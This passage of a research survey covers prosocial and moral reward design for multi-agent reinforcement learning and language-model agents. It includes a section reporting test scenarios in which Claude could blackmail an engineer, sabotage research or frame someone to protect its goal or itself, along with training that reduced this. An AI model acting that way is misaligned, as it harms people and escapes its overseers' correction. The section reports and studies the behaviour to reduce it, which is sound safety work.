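If the designer can tell the others apart, the designer can give each one a separate coefficient. In one test, the shortest path to an exit ran through another agent's garden, and the owner lost 20 points each time an agent crossed it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the acting agent walked through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it went around. With a coefficient of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path as well.

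When all the agents act at the same time, a bonus at the end comes too late. An agent that carries a hammer around long after it last needed it holds up everyone else who needs one. The simultaneous version therefore adds a share of the others' estimated rewards at every step:

reward = α₁ · r₁ + Σᵢ αᵢ · (expected reward of agent i at this step)

In the test of this version, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that only one key could open. An agent lost one point for every step and 100 points if it could not finish. The table shows what the first agent learned to do with α₁ = 1.

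| Coefficient for the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and saves the second 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough. If it lets the second go first, it loses 8 points and saves the second 8, which leaves the total unchanged. A very small coefficient is therefore enough to secure the whole possible gain in total points, provided the first agent's estimate of what the second saves is roughly right. If it thought the key was worth only half a point to the second, it would keep the key at any coefficient below 2.

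In the version where the agents take turns, the first agent could also carry extra wood to the factory for the second. It did so at high coefficients, even though the second agent could have fetched the wood with no more effort. A middle value of the coefficient gave the highest total.

The main limit of this approach is that the other agents follow fixed policies. In the test with the key, the second agent followed a script that had it wait by the key's usual place until the first agent returned it. A second agent that learned might respond to a considerate partner by doing less itself, which is a problem for designs that resist exploitation.

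Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also left open how to obtain realistic value functions. They suggested observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warned that if the value functions are wrong, a designer may believe a policy helps others when it does not. The coefficients are also hard to choose when different agents' rewards are on very different scales, as they may be. Because the basic version counts the effect on others only at the end, an agent that has harmed them may gain by never finishing. This cannot happen if the agent is penalized for every step, later rewards count in full, and the agent can always finish.

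### Imagining oneself in the other's place

An agent does not need its designer's estimates of how its decisions affect others if it assumes that what is good or bad for itself is also good or bad for them. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) builds this assumption into deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate how much future reward each available action will bring.

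Their agent trains two networks. The first estimates its own prospects in the usual way. To train the second, the program takes the situation that follows the agent's action and swaps the positions of the agent and its neighbour. It then uses the first network to estimate how well the agent would do from the neighbour's position. The second network learns the weighted average

β · (own value) + (1 − β) · (own value in the other's place)

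and the agent picks the action with the highest average. The weight β is the agent's selfishness, and at β = 1 the method becomes ordinary Q-learning.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned a point for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500. When the two collided, whichever was above or to the right of the other harmed it. A harmed robot stopped working, and a harmed cat left the room. The cat was the only danger, so a selfish robot benefited from getting rid of it. Less selfish robots harmed fewer cats but learned more slowly and survived less well, though they eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. The robot's reward did not include the cat's welfare. The robot learned that collisions could end its own run, and the swap extended this lesson to the cat.

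In a second test, the robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries, and each battery was worth 0.1 less to its collector than the one before. The division was most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at β = 0.25 it took fewer than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues coded the position swap by hand, and it worked even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view. The estimate also assumes that the neighbour will act as well as the robot would, although both the cat and the human moved at random. A larger problem is that some of the robot's rewards don't apply to its neighbours. A collision is bad for robots and cats alike, but a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would harm a cat.

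### Self-referenced preferences in three games

Mohamed and colleagues applied the same idea to groups in which every agent learns. They kept the preference formulas of the previous section and changed only where the numbers come from. Each agent goes through these steps:

1. During training, it receives every agent's observations and actions, but only its own rewards.
2. It fits a model to its own experience, which predicts its reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
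3. It feeds another agent's observations and action into this model. The output is the reward it would have received in the other's place.
4. It keeps a running total of these estimates for each agent, as Hughes and colleagues did with true rewards.
5. It enters the totals into a standard formula such as inequity aversion.

An agent that only cleans the river could forget the value of an apple, so each agent also stores some moments when it was rewarded and keeps training on them. In some designs, the agent also looks ahead in step 4 by applying its own value function to the other agent's new position, which gives clearer credit for apples that have yet to grow. The agent can include the result of step 5 in its reward, or leave its reward unchanged and use the estimates to decide how strongly to reinforce each action.

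The method depends on all agents in these games earning rewards for the same events and each seeing the world from its own position. A model that fits one agent's view therefore fits every other agent's view too.

Mohamed and colleagues tested the method in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room, the lever game from the previous section. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, three agents must pull the lever at the same moment, losing 1 point each, before the other two can earn 10 points each by leaving. The table compares selfish agents, agents that see others' true rewards and agents that estimate them. Each cell gives the group's total return, then the lowest individual return.

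| Game and preference | Selfish | True rewards | Estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, inequity aversion | about 0; about 0 | 17; −1 | 17; −1 |
| Clean Up, inequity aversion | 248; 5 | 964; 96 | 1,353; 252 |
| Commons Harvest, weight on others' average outcome | 211; 28 | 657; 0.6 | 416; 8.5 |

In Escape Room, the highest possible total is 17, and agents with estimates reached it as reliably as agents with true rewards. But the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost a point each time. When agents used the record of past returns described in the previous section, they shared the lever-pulling more evenly. This raised the poorest agent's return to 1.3 but reduced the total by about a quarter. The total fell because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each decided independently, and exactly three pulled the lever on the first step only 18%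 of the time.

The poorest agent gained the most in Clean Up, where it received more than twice as much when agents used estimates as when they used true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the true rewards were misleading, because an agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Look-ahead more likely explains the gain, since only the estimating agents had it in this comparison. Without it, they collected about half as much in total, less than the agents with true rewards.

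Commons Harvest was the exception. Agents with estimates did better than selfish ones and ate their apples four times later on average, but agents with true rewards collected even more. The estimates were least accurate in this game, partly because the 50-point penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned. With either estimates or true rewards, the worst-off agent got less than the worst-off selfish agent. In the group with true rewards, a single agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. The worst-off agent did best, with 31 apples, in the group whose formula only rescaled each agent's own reward.

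The look-ahead worked poorly once agents could see only part of the map. In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents, which had done well when they could see the whole map, collected no apples, although their reward estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. They were applying their value function to views of places they had not learned to evaluate. Agents that used the estimates only to adjust the strength of reinforcement, and gave weight to others' average outcome, still collected about 1,280 apples.

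Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents that value apples differently, making an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 point to the rest. A self-referenced agent assumes that an apple is worth as much to others as to itself, so it misjudges the value to some of the others. The poorest agent still did better with estimates than with true rewards under all three preferences they tried. Under inequity aversion, it received 224 points with estimates and 117 with true rewards.

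This result supports self-reference less than it seems to. The agents that could see the true values did not act on them either, and in every group the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so misjudging those values had little chance to do harm. The misjudgement was also mild, because every agent wanted apples. If agents are rewarded for entirely different events, an agent cannot use a model of its own reward to work out what the others want.

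### Inferring what others want

An observer can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even if the observer does not share them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by finding rewards that would explain what the agent does. But when agents may care about each other, the same behaviour can have several explanations. A cook who passes ingredients to a colleague may enjoy passing ingredients, or may want to help a colleague who enjoys cooking.

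Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separated the two explanations by watching agents in more than one group. In their model, agent i maximises

Rᵢ = rᵢ + aᵢ · (average of the other agents' r)

where r is what an agent wants for itself and a is its altruism level. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 it values the others' average outcome as much as its own, and negative levels mean that it gains from others' losses. When the cook moves to a shift with a different colleague, the cook's own tastes stay the same, but the wishes of the person who benefits change. An explanation that fits one shift may then fail on the next.

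Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that if each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, an observer can in principle recover all altruism levels exactly and each agent's own rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that agents respond to each other near-optimally with some randomness, that they know one another's rewards, and that their altruism does not depend on whom they are with.

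Their main method first estimates how each agent behaves, then searches for rewards that would make this behaviour close to optimal. They tested it on randomly generated three-player games. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in the altruism levels was 0.024 when the method was given data from several groups and 0.352 when it was given the same amount of data from one group. A second method, which assumed that the agents were in equilibrium, had an error of 0.059 with data from a single group. But the simulated agents did meet that assumption, and the second method was less robust with four players.

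An AI agent can fail to help people if it confuses their own tastes with their feelings about each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis showed this in a simulated kitchen where three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. They inferred the chefs' rewards, then replaced one chef in a pair with an AI partner that acted on the inferred rewards at a chosen level of altruism. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairs, making the partner more altruistic left the remaining chef better off, almost exactly as it did when the partner knew the true rewards. A rival method used only one pair and did not separate the chefs' tastes from their dislike of each other. Making its AI partner more altruistic did not help the remaining chef, and sometimes left the chef worse off. A higher prosocial weight therefore doesn't protect against a wrong estimate of others' rewards, and can make its effects worse.

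All the demonstrations came from simulated agents that fitted the model. People may be kind to one colleague and hostile to another, and they often do not know what their colleagues want, so inferring human preferences is probably harder than these error rates suggest.

### Information that never reaches the objective

An accurate estimate changes nothing unless the agent's objective uses it. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, demonstrated this with a simple agent that tries to keep its own energy near a set level. The agent has one item of food and a partner with less energy, and can eat the food or pass it on. It chooses the action with the best predicted effect on its own internal state. In some versions, part of the partner's distress adds to the agent's own:

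total distress = own distress + coupling strength · partner's distress

With no coupling, the agent always ate the food, whether or not it had access to the partner's energy level. It began to pass the food on when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. When it helped, the agent finished with 0.54 units of energy instead of 0.79, and the partner finished with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

In a longer task, the coupled agent fetched food from one end of a corridor and carried it to its partner at the other. It stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy. When moving and staying alive used more energy, the agent did not rescue its partner at any coupling strength Sanyal tried.

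The negative result follows from the design, because with the coupling off, information about the partner does not enter the score the agent uses to choose. Sanyal acknowledges this and limits the claim to this one controller. The experiment does not rule out that observation alone could lead to helping in a more complex agent, such as one that expects a favour in return. It does show that the ability to recognise need and the motive to respond to it are separate components, so testing whether an agent recognises need provides little evidence of whether it is motivated to respond.

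### Estimating intentions and risks on the road

Drivers' decisions affect people whose aims they can only guess. In 2019, Schwarting and colleagues used social value orientation, the angle from the previous section, to describe how selfish or considerate a driver is. *SocialTraj* (2025) infers the angle from a vehicle's past interactions and uses it to predict the vehicle's path. A driver near 45° tends to yield or merge courteously, while one near 0° often holds the lane aggressively. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) updates the angle from moment to moment for pedestrians and vehicles, based partly on how far their speed is from the human average.

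A single angle may be too simple. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that it cannot distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own outcome and little about others', from a reckless one, who cares little about either. The two require different predictions because a selfish driver will brake to avoid a crash and a reckless one may not. The paper also points out that drivers usually cannot see where others are trying to go, so a considerate driver can take account of another's safety and comfort but not their goals.

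Safety is easier to estimate because nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger et al., 2022) presents a planner that distributes collision risk among road users according to ethical principles. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on that work and adds a better predictor of where other road users will go. Its planner assigns a risk to each road user and compares the possible paths.

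Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that planners of this kind estimate risk only from the car's point of view. The risk can be very different for another road user. A collision does far more harm to a cyclist than to the people in a car, and another driver may not have seen the car approaching in their blind spot. Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as the expected severity of a collision and compute it from both perspectives for each pairing of the car with another road user. An egoistic planner minimises the risk from the car's perspective, an altruistic planner minimises the risk from the other road user's, and a collective planner minimises the average of the two.

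In 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway, the collective planner increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic planner and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk of the three because it put the car in too much danger. The collective planner was not always more cautious. It accelerated into a narrow gap in traffic when others could predict the car's movements well, and slowed down to merge into a larger gap further back when they could not.

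In a representative German survey about how autonomous cars should drive in everyday traffic, Krügel and Uhl (2024, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*) found that participants were willing to take on some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users.

In the simulations, Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain the other road users were about the car, because models of what others expect a car to do are still at an early stage. The other vehicles also kept to their courses whatever the car did, like the second agent in the key test. Real drivers who learn that a certain kind of car gives way may start cutting in front of it, and these simulations cannot show how much of the reduction in risk would remain if they did.

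## Rewarding agents for keeping moral rules

A designer can also reward an agent for how it acts rather than how others fare. An agent can follow a rule such as "do not defect against a partner who has cooperated" without knowing what its partner wants, because the rule depends only on what the two agents did. This avoids most of the estimation problems described in the previous section.

### Moral theories as rewards

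Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, based their rewards on three traditions in moral philosophy. Utilitarians judge an act by how much total welfare it produces. Deontologists judge it by whether it conforms to a duty or norm. Virtue ethicists ask whether it expresses a good trait of character, such as fairness or kindness. In each round of a repeated game, a moral agent receives one of these rewards:

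- utilitarian: its own payoff plus its partner's
- deontological: −ξ if it defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise
- equality: 1 − |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (uᵢ + uⱼ), where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two payoffs
- kindness: ξ if it cooperates, and 0 otherwise

Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5, about equal to the largest payoff in their games. The agents learn from these rewards alone, so under the deontological and kindness rewards, an agent loses no reward when its partner exploits it.

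The table applies the rewards to the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. The deontological column assumes that B cooperated in the previous round.

| Outcome | A's payoff | Utilitarian | Deontological | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Only A defects | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A cooperates | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

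The utilitarian and kindness rewards favour cooperation whatever B does, while the deontological reward favours it only if B cooperated in the previous round. If B defected, all four outcomes are worth 0, so the rule permits either move.

The equality reward is 1 for both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, since each gives the agents equal payoffs. An agent that maximises it tries to match its partner's move, whether that is cooperation or defection. Inequity aversion does not have this flaw, because it still includes the agent's own payoff.

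Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that these are very simple versions of the theories. For example, their deontological rule is a social norm of conditional cooperation, not Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle.

### Which pairs cooperated

Tennant and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. Each agent saw both players' previous moves. The payoffs differed slightly from those above, but each reward favoured the same moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pairs ended up as follows:

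| Pairing | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Any two utilitarian, deontological or kind agents | Both cooperate in every run |
| Selfish agent with any of these | The selfish agent exploits its partner in every run |
| Selfish agent with a selfish or equality agent | Both defect in every run |
| Two equality agents | Both defect in about half of the runs |
| Equality agent with a utilitarian, deontological or kind agent | The equality agent exploits its partner in 15–20% of runs |

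The equality agent was the only moral agent that a selfish partner could not exploit. But it produced less equality than the other moral agents, and it sometimes exploited them, which lowered its own reward. Tennant and colleagues attributed the exploitation to unfinished learning, since the equality agent slowly learned to cooperate in longer runs.

A utilitarian agent gets more reward for cooperating with a defector than for defecting too, because the combined payoff is higher than under mutual defection. The deontological agent does not, since its rule lets it defect against a defector without a penalty. In this experiment, all estimates of future reward started at zero, and after a partner's defection the deontological reward does nothing to separate the estimates for cooperating and defecting. The agent therefore probably kept cooperating with a partner that always defected because of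 how the program broke ties, rather than because of the norm.

Tennant and colleagues also built an agent that combined two virtues. Half of its reward was for equality and half for kindness, with the kindness reward scaled down to 1. With their payoffs, this agent got a reward of 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting, so it still cooperated. Only a very high weight on equality made it more defensive.

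In chicken, selfish agents exploited the cooperative moral agents in about 57% of runs and cooperated with them in most of the rest. In the stag hunt, selfish agents exploited their moral partners in up to 43% of runs. Against a partner that always cooperates, a selfish agent earns the most by always defecting in chicken (5 points instead of 4) and always cooperating in the stag hunt (5 instead of 4). Many of the selfish agents had therefore probably not learned their best strategy by the end of training, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a moral partner improves a selfish agent's behaviour.

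The utilitarian rule and the kindness rule lead to the same moves in all three games. Cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the partner does, so an agent that maximises the total always cooperates, as the kindness rule requires. An agent trained to be utilitarian in these games may have learned only to cooperate.

### Deontological agents that choose defectors

Agents outside the laboratory can often choose whom to deal with. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied populations of 16 agents. In every episode, each agent saw the last move of all the others, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The nine types of agent were the selfish type, the four moral types and an antisocial opposite of each moral type. For example, an anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total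 payoff, and an aggressive agent is rewarded for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of every other type.

By the end of training, about 70% of agents cooperated in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, compared with 60% in populations with a deontological majority. The deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time, but the overall rate was lower because they mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which repeatedly defected against them.

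This choice follows from the moral reward, which a deontological agent can lose only by defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. Every agent in the experiment made a random move 5% of the time, so a deontological agent that chose cooperative partners would sometimes break the rule by accident. It could not break the rule with a partner that had just defected. Deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, though their moral reward was often high. The antisocial agents they chose did especially well.

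The rule penalises betraying a cooperator but gives no credit for cooperating with one, so the agent's safest course is to avoid cooperators. A designer could try rewarding the agent for cooperating with a partner that has just cooperated, which would give it a reason to look for such partners. The agent would also need a reason to avoid defectors that choose it as a partner.

Selfish agents cooperated most in the population with a majority of equality agents. They learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time there, about as often as the equality agents did. In the population with a utilitarian majority, they cooperated 10% of the time by the later stages of training. Yet the population with an equality majority cooperated less overall than the other populations with a moral majority, and its equal outcomes came as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

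Designers can also model a virtue as a lasting disposition instead of a reward for single acts. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) simulated populations of 100 agents whose courage and generosity could change through learning and inheritance. Agents that learned from praise and blame did only marginally better than agents that did not learn. Among those that did not learn, the most self-sacrificing were more likely to die and so had fewer offspring, and the most sacrificial behaviour disappeared. Like the deontological agents, they lost out to others by keeping to their virtues.

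### Teaching the rules to a language model

A language model already has some knowledge of what words like "points" and "another agent" mean, so a rule it learns in one game might apply in others. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tested this with Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. In the prompt, they gave the model the moves of the previous round and a payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone defector gets 4 points. They told it to choose between "action1" and "action2" to get the highest possible score. They left out the name of the game and the words "cooperate" and "defect" so that the model could not simply recall what it had read about the dilemma.

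They trained copies of the model with different rewards, mostly against *tit-for-tat*, a fixed strategy that repeats the other player's last move. Every copy also lost 6 points whenever its answer was not one of the two actions.

| Reward | What the model learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | To defect |
| −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated | Almost never to defect against a cooperator, and to cooperate in general |
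| Sum of both payoffs | To cooperate |
| Its own payoff, with the same −3 penalty | To cooperate about half the time, but to avoid defecting against a cooperator |

The selfish model did badly even at earning points for itself. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points per round, whereas steady defection soon earns only 1. The training probably rewarded each move separately, so the model got no credit when its cooperation led the opponent to cooperate in the next round.

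The last reward in the table is the most relevant to an agent that may meet exploiters, because it favours conditional cooperation. With these payoffs, defecting always brings 1 point more than cooperating, before any penalty. The penalty of 3 outweighs that point after the opponent has cooperated, but it doesn't apply after the opponent has defected, so defecting is then better. The reward thus combines a moral limit with the agent's own interest. In the version of the dilemma used in the first section, where a lone defector gets 5, the penalty would have to exceed 2 to have the same effect.

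When two models learned at the same time, the selfish and deontological rewards gave similar results, but models given the other two rewards defected slightly more often.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral training can reverse selfish training. They trained models on their own payoffs for 500 episodes, then switched to the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. The models became more cooperative, though less so than models that had received the moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests, the two groups behaved similarly. This "unlearning" changes the model's priorities, but the model may still know how to play selfishly.

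### Transfer to other matrix games

For the transfer test, the models played five games against an opponent that moved at random, with the moves relabelled "action3" and "action4". The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, chicken, Bach or Stravinsky (two players want to do the same thing but prefer different options) and a coordination game in which the players' combined payoff is highest if both defect. Tennant and colleagues measured *moral regret*, the difference between the highest moral reward a model could have received and the moral reward it received.

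The deontological model had very low regret in all five games. It almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and it mostly defected after the opponent defected. During training, however, it had learned to cooperate in general, so the same norm can lead to different treatment of defectors.

The utilitarian model transferred less well. It cooperated almost every time, regardless of the payoffs or what its opponent had done. This worked well in the games where cooperation raises the total payoff, but poorly in the coordination game where both agents should defect. The model had learned to cooperate, which was the utilitarian choice in its training game, rather than to maximise the total payoff.

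Labels may explain part of the transfer. In the tests with new labels, cooperation still had the lower number, so a model that had learned to prefer the lower-numbered action would also have cooperated in every game. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the models' behaviour changed because they could not apply the labels in reverse. The models also tended to repeat their choices from the prisoner's dilemma when a prompt used the training labels but had no payoffs. This looks more like a habit, because the labels have no moral meaning without payoffs, although Tennant and colleagues interpret it as consistent with the learned values. The deontological model's success is harder to explain this way because the model changed its move in response to its opponent.

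The results are weak evidence about how a model would behave in open-ended work, because all five games had the same format, with a table of payoffs and two permitted answers. An agent that negotiates a contract or manages a shared budget has to notice for itself that a decision affects someone else and work out what would count as cooperation. Behaviour varies even between simple games. The untrained models in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) all cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game.

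### Acting as if everyone did the same

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used a moral preference closer to Kant's test. Economists call an agent with this preference *homo moralis*, in contrast to the self-interested *homo economicus*. Its utility for a strategy x is

V(x) = (1 − κ) · π(x, ŷ) + κ · π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the agent's own expected payoff when it plays x and its partner plays y, and ŷ is what it expects its partner to do. The first term represents ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would get if its partner used the same strategy, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on this imagined outcome. Lu and colleagues also use a longer version that adds the envy and guilt penalties of inequity aversion.

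In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 to this agent, since both terms are 3. Defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, because the agent gets 5 but would get only 1 if both agents defected, so cooperating is better when κ is above 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when κ is above 1/3. An agent with κ above 1/2 therefore cooperates even with a partner that always defects, which makes it as easy to exploit as the utilitarian agent.

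Homo moralis does not always cooperate. In one of the games Lu and colleagues used, two players move in turn, and each is equally likely to go first. Both get 45 if they cooperate and 15 if they defect. If the first player cooperates and the second defects, the first gets 10 and the second gets 90. Two players who cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second average 50 each, because each gets 10 half the time and 90 the other half. This is more than the 45 each would get if both always cooperated. With κ = 1, homo moralis therefore defects against a partner who cooperated first, whereas an agent with a strong aversion to unequal outcomes would cooperate.

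Lu and colleagues taught these preferences by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They worked out the best choice in several games under each utility function, wrote out the reasoning behind it, and trained GPT-4o on a small set of these examples. Without this training, GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. Both trained versions were more consistent and acted more in line with their intended preferences.

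They then tested the models in two unfamiliar settings. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both versions gave answers that favored cars that save the most lives. When family members would be at risk, the self-interested version's answers became less favorable to buying such a car, while the moral version's answers did not change.

In the other setting, the models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged collusion, all charged more than the competitive price, but the moral version charged the least and the original GPT-4o the most. When the prompt emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged much less.

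If the utility function is applied to the two firms, a positive κ should push prices above the competitive level, because when both firms charge the same price, each earns most at the monopoly price. Under the competitive prompt, the moral version moved towards lower prices instead. It may have learned a looser idea of moral behaviour, one that includes fairness to customers. Lower prices are good for customers, but this result means that a designer cannot use the formula to predict what the model will do in a new setting.

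### Written dilemmas

A model can also learn to reason about a dilemma in words, which might help it recognise the same principle in a new situation. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) used dilemmas with two options, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each dilemma under utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics and chose an option under each framework. For the wounded enemy, it chose to kill under utilitarianism and to refuse under the other two.

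An and Du then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, separately on each theory. It received 3 points for choosing the theory's option, −1 for the other option and −3 for an unclear answer. It also received a bonus of 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that appeared on a list of the theory's typical vocabulary, up to 2 points. Even with the full bonus, choosing the other option earned only 1 point, less than the 3 points for choosing the theory's option with no bonus.

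For each theory, An and Du trained the model on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed and tested it on 50 others. They scored the model's alignment with each of the three theories, with the scores summing to 1.

| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian and deontological gains suggest that the models learned more than the answers to particular dilemmas, but the scores make the gains look better than they are. The scoring formula can magnify small differences, so 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice in 96% of cases. An and Du also report each model's best test score at any point in training, and the deontological model's score fell after the halfway mark. They say virtue training failed because the model already leaned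 towards virtue ethics, though a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

The model also learned Claude Sonnet 4's judgments of what each theory recommends, which may differ from a philosopher's. The test dilemmas were new, but they came from the same collection and again offered two ready-made options. The model could choose the right option without giving anything up, unlike an agent in a social dilemma.

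### Why explanations carried over further than examples

The most informative evidence on whether moral training generalises comes from tests that let a model act with tools and give it a reason to behave badly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses fictional scenarios in which Claude could protect or advance its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to reduce this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. The sizes below are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

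| Additional training | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The assistant behaved well in all the examples modelled on the tests. Examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. The more effective examples differed mainly in that the assistant more often explained its decision in terms of its values, and this lowered the rate from 15% to 3%.

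The advice examples were much less like the tests. A person described a situation in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would help them reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant explained what they should do. The assistant did not face this choice itself and had no tools to use. Yet these examples worked as well as a set of texts 28 times larger about situations like the tests. Claude revised each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

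Separate audits showed that the test scores could be misleading. Training on situations like the tests improved the scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on situations like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on situations like the tests. Training on such situations can therefore leave a problem in place that the tests no longer detect.

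Training on text that contained no replies from Claude also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

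Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before fine-tuning models on examples of behaviour, they trained them on documents about the values the models were meant to have. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been given. Examples of behaviour usually fit more than one principle, and if nothing in the training points to the right one, a model can learn another. Tennant's utilitarian model learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total, in a game where every example of maximising the total was also an example of cooperating.

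Rewarding moral conduct would therefore probably teach an agent more if the training games sometimes required it to defect for the common good, and if it also learned why each choice was right. None of these studies tested that combination. In the Claude experiments, a single AI could harm people to protect its goal or itself, but it never faced another agent that was learning to exploit its principles.

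## Cooperating without being exploited

An agent that cooperates whatever its partner does gives the partner no reason to cooperate in return. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 0 in every round against a defector, which gets 5. *Exploitation* means gaining at the expense of an agent that keeps cooperating. A partner that learns from reward will discover it by trial and error, without needing a plan.

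Rewarding an agent for others' payoffs can make it easier to exploit, because it discourages retaliation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model to influence how its opponent learned. In one variant, they rewarded it with the sum of both players' payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it ended up cooperating while its opponent defected. In their version of the game, a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0, so retaliating would have cut that round's total from 4 to 2, even if it eventually taught the opponent to cooperate.

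### Tit-for-tat

The simplest defence is to make cooperation conditional. Tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod popularised, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds against a partner that always defects, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Its total of 9 is only one point less than it would have scored by always defecting. With a partner that always cooperates, both score 30.

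Tit-for-tat also gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. A partner that defects once and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. If it discounts the next round by a factor γ, cooperating is better when 3 + 3γ exceeds 5, so γ must be above 2/3. A partner that expects the relationship to end soon, or cares little about later rounds, will still defect.

A single mistake can start a long feud. In this run, both agents play tit-for-tat, but A defects by accident in round 3.

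| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect (mistake) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
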